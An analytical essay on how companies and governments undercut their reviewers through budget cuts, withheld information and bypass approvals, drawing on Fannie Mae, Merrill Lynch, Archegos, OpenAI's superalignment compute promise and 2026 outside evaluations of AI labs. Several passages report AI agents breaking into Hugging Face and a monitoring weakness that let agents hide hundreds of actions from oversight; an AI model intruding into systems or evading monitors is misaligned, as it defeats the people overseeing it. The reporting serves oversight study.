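The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers sometimes had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newer models, compared with months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could explain much of the change, because a computer can repeat a known test quickly, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

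A team with an approved budget can still run short of compute, the computing power used to train, run and test AI models. AI companies share a limited number of chips among many teams, so a job may have to wait. Suppose a safety test needs five days on the chips and the release is seven days away. If the test waits four days behind a product team's work, the results arrive two days after the release, even though nobody refused the request.

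### Capacity compared with risk

A reviewer's delays grow faster than the workload. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, files arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in turn, and each review takes a random amount of time. If the reviewer is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average file waits ρ/(1 − ρ) times the length of an average review.

A modest increase in work can overwhelm a review team whose budget hasn't changed. If reviews take one day on average, a file waits four days for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time. If the business sends 12.5% more files, she is busy 90% of the time and the wait rises to nine days. At 95% the wait is nineteen days, and at 100% the backlog grows without limit. Real teams share work and put urgent files first, so their delays will differ.

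An overloaded reviewer can keep up by checking each file less thoroughly, but she then loses real authority over the decision. People outside the team may not notice, because she still signs every file on time.

A large headcount or budget is hard to interpret without knowing the workload. Microsoft's count of more than 400 people working on responsible AI would be more informative beside the number of products they have to check. A smaller workload can also justify a cut, as when a bank stops lending against half-built offices and may need fewer risk analysts. The volume of lending is only a rough measure of workload, since €1 billion of ordinary mortgages usually takes less work to judge than €1 billion of complicated property deals.

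### Fannie Mae's risk budget

Fannie Mae, which Congress chartered to support the US housing market by buying and guaranteeing home loans, planned to take more risk while its chief risk officer was complaining about his budget. Enrico Dallavecchia left JPMorgan Chase in June 2006 to become the first person to hold that post. A few weeks earlier, Fannie Mae had agreed to pay $400 million in penalties for accounting fraud and had promised to improve its controls, according to Treasury & Risk's *With Both Eyes Open* (2006). Dallavecchia had good formal standing because he reported to the chief executive, Daniel Mudd, and to the board.

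By then, Fannie Mae was changing which loans it bought. Waxman (2008), in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*, described a confidential June 2005 presentation that gave management the choice to keep to safer loans or "meet the market where the market is", which meant buying more subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit records) and other risky mortgages. Waxman chaired the House committee that investigated Fannie Mae and a similar company, Freddie Mac, and had nearly 400,000 of their documents.

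On 28 October 2006 Dallavecchia emailed Mudd about a "serious problem" at Fannie Mae, an emerging pattern of "inadequate regard for the control process". He wrote again on 16 July 2007, after the board had heard that the company had "the will and the money" to change its culture and support more credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. Dallavecchia said this was false. He wrote that the company was "not even close" to having proper controls and objected to the cut in his own budget: "I get a 16 percent budget cut. Do I look so stupid?"

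Mudd answered in a March 2010 interview with Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff. *Memorandum for the Record* (Morain, 2010) summarizes the interview but does not transcribe it. Mudd's lawyers at Paul Hastings (2010) later asked the Commission not to present his statements as exact quotations.

According to Morain, Mudd said that 16% was a starting point for discussion in every department, not a final decision. Fannie Mae wanted to cut its own costs before asking investors for capital. Dallavecchia had thought the figure was fixed, and the problem was solved once he learned that it wasn't. Mudd didn't believe the proposal had stopped him from building up the risk function, but in hindsight he would have raised it in person, especially because risk staff were hard to hire. He also disputed the claim about controls, saying that Dallavecchia was frustrated when he wrote the email and that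 their other conversations had a different tone.

Mudd may well be right that the 16% was negotiable. Neither Waxman nor Morain gives the risk function's final budget, so the email shows only that a cut was proposed. But even as a starting point, cutting the same percentage everywhere is a problem because it treats the risk function like any other cost, even though the company's plans would give it more to do. If the full 16% cut had gone through while credit risk grew by a hypothetical 20%, the company would have had 30% less money for review per unit of risk.

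The company's plan for 2007 to 2011, which Mudd approved, included the sentence "Now is the time to take more risk". Mudd told the Commission's staff that taking risk and managing it were inseparable under the plan. Fannie Mae was to build a facility to insure, restructure or sell the parts of loan packages it didn't want to keep, but the facility never came into operation. Fannie Mae did buy more mortgage insurance, and Mudd said it began to tighten its standards in mid-2007. But its purchases of riskier loans had already peaked in 2006, according to company data that the Commission's staff cited. The failed facility is probably better evidence that controls lagged behind the plan than the disputed 16% is.

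In August 2008 Fannie Mae's regulator wrote to the company about long vacancies in its oversight of market risk, the risk of losses from changes in interest rates and prices. The vacancies fit both Dallavecchia's complaint that the company neglected controls and Mudd's remark that risk staff were hard to find. To tell these explanations apart, a board could ask when the company advertised each post, what salary it offered and whether it turned down suitable candidates.

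Later that month the board forced out Dallavecchia and two other executives but kept Mudd, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Board Sides With Mudd in Management Shakeup* (2008). The government took control of the company in September. In 2011 the SEC brought civil fraud charges against Dallavecchia himself, along with Mudd and a third executive, accusing them of hiding risky mortgages from investors. Dallavecchia settled for $25,000 in 2015, while Mudd denied wrongdoing and refused to settle, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Former Fannie CEO Refuses to Settle, Argues to Drop Case* (2016).

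More money for the risk function might not have saved Fannie Mae. In sworn written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), Mudd denied that poor risk management had caused the failure. He blamed inconsistent government action and the law that confined the company to US housing, where prices fell by about 30%. A company with all its assets in one falling market would have lost a lot of money under any risk officer. A stronger risk function might still have reduced the losses by limiting the riskiest purchases.

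### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

When OpenAI created the superalignment team in July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to the problem of controlling AI more capable than people. Leike, the team's co-head, wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

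The company ended the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, then reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Six unnamed people familiar with the team's work told him that it got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. They said teams could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely turned the superalignment team down. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

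Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever never came back to work after the dispute, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. If that is right, the team's compute depended partly on one person's standing with other executives, and a team in that position can lose resources without anyone deciding to weaken it.

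OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep improving with each new model. They wanted closer testing of models under development and put less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones. Those priorities are a defensible basis for allocating scarce chips and could explain why the team's requests failed, but they don't explain why the company had promised the chips to a different kind of work.

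It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect the full 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Under the last of these schedules, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 and still been on track. But without a schedule, a team can't plan its experiments or show that an executive who refuses a request for compute is breaking the promise.

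In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the commitment, and requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

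The 2023 announcement partly supports that answer. In it, OpenAI called the superalignment team its main bet but said it expected many other teams to contribute. It also described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20%, it can meet part of the promise with compute it would have used anyway.

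That summer, Altman gave yet another version, promising "at least 20%" of the company's computing resources for safety efforts across the company, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024) reported. Read literally, this is a share of all OpenAI's computing resources, which would be a far larger commitment than a share of what it had secured by July 2023.

### What a fixed amount is worth in a growing company

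The difference between those two versions grows every year. In this illustration, OpenAI has 100 units of compute in July 2023, and its compute triples each year, which is an invented growth rate. The third column shows the result if the company reserves 20 units for safety every year, and the last column shows the result if it spreads 20 units evenly over four years.

| Date | Total compute | 20 units as a share of the total | 5 units as a share of the total |
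|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If OpenAI's computing power grew from 100 units to 900 in two years, 20% of the original stock would be 20 units, or about 2.2% of the new total. A promise of 20% of current compute would require 180 units by then. OpenAI could therefore keep its original promise in full while safety research shrank to a very small share of its computing power.

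A small share may be enough. The team had about 25 people, who could run only so many experiments, and researchers can study some safety problems on small models. Other work has to use the newest model and needs more compute as models grow. If one such test needs three times as much compute each year, 20 units cover only a ninth as many tests in July 2025 as in July 2023. A board that approves a promise like this should therefore ask whether it covers a fixed amount or a share, who may use the compute, and how much the company will release each quarter.

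### Safety staff and monitoring at OpenAI

Figures on safety work at AI companies often come from the companies themselves or from people who have left them. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, estimated for Fortune that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He attributed the fall to individual departures, not to a coordinated exit. An OpenAI spokesperson didn't address the number but said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

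The estimate depends on whom Kokotajlo counted, and OpenAI had other employees working on the safety of current products. But it shows how a team can shrink by half without a budget cut if the company doesn't replace people who leave. If the rest of a company doubled over the same period, the ratio of safety staff to other employees would fall by almost three-quarters.

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had expanded the automated monitoring of its most capable models. The monitoring used "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The number matches the 2023 promise by coincidence. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of its inference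 compute, the monitoring would use the equivalent of 2% of all its inference compute.

Besides a research team, the money pays for software that reads the models' written reasoning and monitors their internal activity. The software passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops the run if staff can't clear it in that time.

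This arrangement changes who suffers when there are too few reviewers. At Elena's bank, an analyst shortage means loans go ahead with less scrutiny. In OpenAI's system, runs stop when too few people are available to answer alerts, so researchers who want to finish their runs have a reason to support more safety staff. They also have a reason to press for quicker clearances, so OpenAI would need to track how often staff clear an alert that later proves serious.

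### The inspectors general council

An unusually open case of defunding occurred in the US government in 2025. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. Congress created a council in 2008 to train them, coordinate their work and examine complaints against them. Most of the council's money comes from the inspectors general's budgets, but it can't spend that money until the White House Office of Management and Budget releases it.

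In September 2025 the budget office told the council it would receive no money for the fiscal year starting 1 October. The council's website, which collected the inspectors' reports, went offline, as did the sites it hosted for several inspectors general. A spokesman for the budget office said that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan. Two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, objected that the administration was withholding money for work that Congress had required. In November the office released part of the money, and the council restored its website.

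Congress had not abolished the council or voted to reduce its funds, but the White House could stop its work because it controlled the release of the money. A company's executives may keep the same power over a ring-fenced budget, even though they have no right to cut it. Unlike OpenAI's superalignment team, the council had a legal mandate and allies in Congress, and anyone who visited its website could see that it had closed. The refusal of the team's requests for compute became public only after the team was gone.

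## Withholding information from reviewers

A reviewer can have a secure post, a full team and enough money, and still know too little to object. The people she reviews supply most of what she knows, so when they withhold information, some real authority over the decision shifts from her to them.

### Five ways to leave a reviewer uninformed

Late notice gives a reviewer the facts without enough time to analyse them. Suppose Elena needs four days to analyse a €40 million property loan, but the file reaches her two days before the credit committee meets. She can ask for a delay, settle for a partial analysis or object without a full explanation. If she asks for a delay every time, her colleagues will soon complain that she holds up business.

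Excluding a reviewer from meetings deprives her of information that may exist nowhere else. People often settle a deal in conversation and write down only the result, so the minutes won't show which doubts the lenders raised and then dropped.

A filtered summary can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the lending departments report that their 100 property loans average 60% of the value of the buildings. That average is correct if 80 of the loans are at 50% and the other 20 are at 100%. After a small fall in prices, the buildings behind those 20 loans would be worth less than the loans, but Elena can't see this from the average.

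The lenders can also refuse to give Elena the underlying data, perhaps by citing customer privacy or a system that only they can log in to. Or a confidentiality rule may stop their staff from talking to her even when they want to. Banks need some rules like this, because people could trade on news of a client's planned takeover. But the bank could let Elena sign the same confidentiality agreement as the bankers who work on the deal, so the need to keep it secret from the market is a poor reason to exclude her.

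### Why withholding is hard to prove

A reviewer may never learn that her company kept a file from her, whereas she would know if it dismissed her. Suppose Elena's bank makes 200 large loans a year, but the lending departments send her the files for only 180. Even if she reviews those faultlessly, she can't learn from them that the other 20 exist. If she finds one of the missing loans, the department can say it left the file out by mistake, and that may well be true.

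To find the missing files, Elena needs a second source that the lenders don't control. The accounts department records every payment, so she could pick 20 of the 200 loans at random from its records and look for the matching files. With 20 files missing, she would have about an 89% chance of discovering at least one of them. This check doesn't work for information that leaves no other record, such as a trader's private doubts about a position.

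A pattern is better evidence of intent than a single gap. If Elena gets routine files ten days before a decision but gets files on the property loans she has criticized only two days before, she can show the board the difference. The lenders might answer that property deals take longer to prepare because they are complicated. She could then check whether those files also came late before she began to object, and when other departments received them.

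### John Breit at Merrill Lynch

John Breit, a former physicist, was once among the most powerful risk managers at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. As head of market risk, he reported directly to the chief financial officer and had access to the board, according to *All The Devils Are Here* (McLean and Nocera, 2010). He got much of his information by talking to people. He told the ProPublica reporter Jesse Eisinger that he had chosen Wall Street over naval intelligence and "ended up running a spy network" (Eisinger's column, reposted by climateerinvest as *Instead of fixating on models, risk managers need to develop what spies*, 2013). In a later interview, he advised risk managers to gain traders' confidence and make them explain why their risks would pay off (O'Reilly, *John Breit*, 2014).

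Breit told Eisinger that he lost his access to trading information before the firm's mortgage losses. He resigned as head of market risk in 2005, according to BankTech's summary of the column. In September 2007 Stan O'Neal, the chief executive, sent for him, although the two had not spoken in years. The following month Merrill announced mortgage losses of $7.9 billion, nearly twice what it had forecast to investors three weeks earlier, and O'Neal left within days.

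The official findings support part of this story. In its 2011 report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cited Merrill as an example of failed risk management, describing the "costly surprise" when its top managers realized that the firm held $55 billion in supposedly very safe mortgage securities. In March 2008, bank supervisors from five countries published a comparison of large financial firms, which they did not name. They found that firms that shared information well across departments and with senior management had generally come through 2007 better.

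Neither finding shows that anyone hid the mortgage holdings from Breit. Merrill built up much of the $55 billion after he resigned as head of market risk, so checking it was mainly his successors' job. Top executives may have been surprised simply because people who could see the positions trusted the high credit ratings and saw no reason to raise an alarm. Breit also described his lost access after the losses had shown that asking questions was valuable.

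Breit's case does show how a reviewer can lose information without anyone refusing a request. Traders had no duty to confide in him. If traders stop talking to a risk manager because the manager has lost standing, or because their own boss dislikes them doing so, the manager loses what they would have said but still has the same reports and the same right to ask for data.

### What OpenAI's board knew

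A board depends on the chief executive it oversees for much of its information. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had more than once given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the board could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

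Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. He said he had discussed release plans with the board, and that the company had launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview without expecting its success. OpenAI described his ownership of the fund as a temporary arrangement that gave him no financial interest in it.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, answered Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, it found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the old board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or hearing his side.

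The review and Toner's account conflict less than the public argument suggests. Directors who believe a chief executive is keeping things from them will lose trust in him, whether or not any product is dangerous. But OpenAI never published the full report, and the summary it released doesn't address her three examples. The papers that management sent the board in 2022 and 2023 would probably show whether at least the first two are accurate.

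Ilya Sutskever, who also voted for the dismissal, testified in a deposition in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had not shown it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the matter disappear. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge.

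The directors therefore received information by a route that Altman didn't control, but someone had selected that information too, and they acted on it without hearing his answer. A company director normally has a legal right to inspect the company's records, which few risk officers have. But to use that right before November 2023, the board would have had to suspect that there was a fund or a launch to ask about.

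### Terms of access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can sometimes publish the terms of their access to a company, which internal reviewers can seldom do. The arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 therefore show unusually clearly how access shapes a review.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by staff, on company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified this.

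People from the same two organizations also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described their terms in detail. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. At Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then gave six METR employees wider access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

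| Review in 2026 | Could see | Could question | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring (METR, Redwood; July–August) | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Broad summary only. OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers could not disclose the redactions on their own. |
| Hugging Face attack (METR, Redwood; July–August) | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 of their messages and files | OpenAI staff who made time for them | OpenAI could redact anything non-public. The reviewers could state whether this affected their conclusions. |
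| Whether OpenAI's models subvert controls (Apollo; announced November) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Research speed at Anthropic (METR; August–October) | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models | Employees, in interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR could disclose that it had done so. |
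| Anthropic's risks and safety practices (METR; from October) | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | No approval needed. Redactions only in listed categories, such as customer data and legal advice. |

The scope a company sets for a review can matter as much as what it redacts. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026 and excluded its own inquiry and planned repairs, so Wijk and colleagues could not confirm what OpenAI wrote about either. They added that OpenAI was still investigating at the time and that its understanding kept changing, which is a fair reason not to ask outsiders to audit its conclusions yet.

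OpenAI first planned for Wijk and colleagues to spend only two days on site. After they noted in their second report that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back, for a total of six days, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They thought this greatly strengthened their work. They spotted the gap because they had time to compare one set of records with another, but they needed the company's agreement to fill it. The access had been contentious inside OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, who heads research and safety, wanted to be sure that outsiders wouldn't see the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

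Trade secrets also limited what readers could see. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. A rival could learn something about how a model works from long extracts of its reasoning, but without them, readers who want to judge an agent's motives have to trust the paraphrase.

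More unusually, Wijk and colleagues admitted that concern about future access influenced some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, since a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators again. They stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it relies on companies to invite it, and an evaluator who can be shut out next time has some of the same reasons for caution as a risk officer who can be fired.

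#### Talking to employees

OpenAI's terms for Apollo put the tightest limits on conversation. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee has told it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

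Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor was switched off for a week. Under these rules, the engineer can't tell an assessor this in private without approval, and might stay silent for fear of the company's reaction. That fear would have some basis, because OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, some of them over unapproved contact with an outsider. The rules also have a legitimate purpose. An employee may be mistaken or may reveal a secret unrelated to safety, and an attestation lets the company correct errors before Apollo publishes them.

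Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

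In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objected that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI. But the nonprofit Transluce, one of the assessors, also acknowledged in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's and that it could not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

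Transluce negotiated two useful protections. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. An internal reviewer could keep a similar record of refused requests for the directors, though it wouldn't reveal documents she had never heard of.

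#### Redactions at Anthropic

A reviewer can have wide access and still be unable to show the public much of its evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR, which took no payment, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. METR found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

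In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drove the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the danger METR was studying. The argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to hide almost any detail of its research, and only METR can judge whether Anthropic used it sparingly.

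METR's access also made it possible to compare Anthropic's public summary with the fuller private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

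The public sentence was therefore accurate, but a reader couldn't have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

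Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR gives the evaluators a stronger position. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that they can explain what kind of material the company removed and whether they think the removal was justified, and that Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervisors placing examiners inside large banks. But employees may not share details of model architectures with METR, because Anthropic considers the risk of leaks too high. An evaluator would need those details to check whether Anthropic was building the kind of hard-to-monitor model that the dismissed OpenAI researchers opposed.

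### Inspectors general and the meaning of "all"

A confidentiality rule can limit even a broad right to information. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave US federal inspectors general access to "all records" of the agencies they oversee. But in 2010 the FBI, part of the Justice Department, began to raise legal objections to handing over certain records, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). POGO's *IG independence protected by passage of Empowerment Act* recounted that the department and other agencies also started to vet and redact sensitive documents before handing them over, which delayed the inspectors' work.

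In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sided with the FBI on part of the dispute. It concluded that the inspector general's right to "all" records did not override other laws that restrict the disclosure of grand jury material, wiretaps and consumer credit information. According to a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel, the inspector general could have grand jury and wiretap material for reviews connected to criminal law enforcement, but not for those with an "attenuated" connection or none. Credit information had a similar limit tied to counterintelligence.

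There were serious arguments for this reading. Grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and people whom prosecutors never charge, and Congress had written those limits for specific kinds of record. But if the department decided whether a review was connected closely enough to law enforcement, it controlled what its own investigator could see. DOJ OIG (2015) responded that the opinion undermined the office's independence, and Inspector General Michael Horowitz took the complaint to the Senate in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* (Horowitz, 2015). The inspectors general's council, which lost its funding a decade later, also warned Congress that the opinion "sharply curtails" Horowitz's authority (CIGIE, 2015).

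Congress first used its control of spending, barring the Justice Department in December 2015 from using that fiscal year's money to deny its inspector general timely access to records. In an April 2016 opinion, the department's lawyers concluded that until the fiscal year ended, officials were both allowed and required to disregard the secrecy limits when making disclosures to the inspector general (Department of Justice, 2016).

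The Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016 made the change permanent for inspectors general across the government. According to an editor's note that the Department of Justice added to its 2015 opinion, the act gives them timely access to all records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a law passed by Congress expressly refers to the inspector general and limits that access.

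The 2016 act reversed the burden in disputes over access. Under the 2015 opinion, an inspector general needed a law that clearly overrode the secrecy rules, but now an agency that wants to refuse needs a law that names the inspector general. If a company merely promises its reviewer "all information," its lawyers can still treat the confidentiality policy as an exception. Even under the act, an inspector general has to learn that a record exists before asking for it.

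## Going around the reviewer with a second approval path

A reviewer may know everything about a risky decision and still have no effect on it, because someone else can approve it. At Elena's bank, the chief executive's new committee for important clients can approve property loans of up to €50 million without her.

An approval process must specify what triggers a review, who must agree, what happens after a refusal and who can override it. Suppose Elena's bank used to send her all property loans above €10 million, and she could veto any of them. The lending department could appeal to the credit committee. If the committee sided with her, the chief executive could still approve the loan, but he had to write down his reasons and tell the board's risk committee.

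### Where review becomes optional

Executives can make Elena's review optional at any point in this process:

- The lending department can split a €24 million loan into three of €8 million, so that none of them reaches her.
- The bank can raise the threshold from €10 million to €50 million.
- Another committee can approve the loan, as the one for important clients does.
- The bank can replace her veto with a right to be consulted, record her objection in the minutes and lend the money anyway.

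Any of these changes may have a good reason. The three loans may really be for three separate buildings, and inflation may have made the old threshold too low. A board judging such a change can ask how many of last year's loans Elena would not have seen under the new rule, and how many of those she objected to.

### Overrides and bypasses

A bypass is a decision made without a review that the company's own rules require. It differs from an override, in which someone senior goes ahead despite a reviewer's objection or a breached limit. If somebody documents an override, a board can later find out who decided, what the reviewer objected to and why the decision-maker disagreed. A bypass leaves no objection to record, and the reviewer may not know that anyone made a decision.

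Records of overrides also help a board assess the reviewer's judgment. Suppose Elena objects to 40 of the bank's 200 large loans and the chief executive overrides her on 36. That could mean he ignores her or she is too cautious. But if 9 of those 36 borrowers later default (25%), compared with 4 of the 160 she didn't object to (2.5%), her objections clearly identified riskier loans. The board can't make this comparison for loans approved without her review.

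The bank's rules now allow the committee for important clients to approve loans without Elena, so the committee isn't a bypass in this sense. But it still produces no record of what she would have objected to, and the board learns as little as it would from a bypass.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, couldn't pay what it owed. Archegos managed the private fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. The bank's board asked four directors and the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other data, and is unusually detailed about who approved what.

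Archegos mostly used swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it didn't own. Credit Suisse protected itself by buying the shares or making an offsetting swap. But if the shares fell and Archegos couldn't pay, the bank would lose whatever Archegos's deposit, called margin, didn't cover. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the standard margin on new swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. If a $100 million position fell by 30% and Archegos defaulted, the bank would then lose $22.5 million instead of $10 million.

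Two groups watched the Archegos account. One was a risk unit that the PRA, the UK's bank regulator, described as a first-line function, meaning it was part of the business that served Archegos. The other was the credit risk department, which was independent of that business and set the limits.

The department capped Archegos's potential exposure, a statistical estimate of how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, at $20 million. It also capped the loss in a simulated market crash, after subtracting margin, at $250 million. Archegos exceeded the crash limit almost every week from mid-July 2020 until it defaulted. The bank responded mainly by changing the tests and the limits.

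| Date | Breach | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About $850 million in the crash test, against a limit of $250 million | The bank switched to a milder crash test. |
| October 2020 | $799 million in another test, against a $400 million cap for the UK subsidiary that held the swaps | The bank raised the cap to $900 million for about six weeks and later extended the increase. |
| December 2020 | Still over the limits | The bank moved the swaps to a subsidiary with an $800 million cap, which Archegos exceeded immediately. |
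| January–February 2021 | $46 million of potential exposure, against a limit of $20 million | The bank raised this limit to $50 million and the crash limit to $500 million, while lowering Archegos's credit rating. |
| February 2021 | About $1.4 billion in the original crash test, against the new limit of $500 million | Credit risk staff asked for about $1 billion in extra margin. The bank obtained $500 million. |

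The milder test assumed that shares in developed markets would fall by 20% instead of 30%. On a hypothetical $5 billion of shares with $500 million of margin, that change cuts the estimated loss from $1 billion to $500 million without reducing the bank's exposure. The head of the business's risk unit argued that Archegos held easily sold shares in large companies and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. But the business never seriously considered using its rights against Archegos because it feared losing the client.

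The credit risk department took part in nearly all of this. It agreed to the milder test, requested the temporary increase itself and recommended the higher limits. It had some reason to discount the potential-exposure figures, because a new model had produced errors, but the crash tests showed the same danger. The $50 million limit was also five times the maximum in the bank's guidelines for a fund with Archegos's new rating. Potential exposure had reached $213 million by 21 January, before the investment bank's chief risk officer approved the increase.

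Some of the department's junior staff objected. On 1 September 2020 the analyst who covered Archegos wrote that his department was "beyond full" and that any new position needed more margin. Two days later he told his supervisor that everyone in the business's risk unit whom he trusted to push back had left, and that a salesperson now ran the unit. His supervisor agreed that the unit wasn't doing enough. According to Credit Suisse, more senior risk staff did not support such warnings with any urgency.

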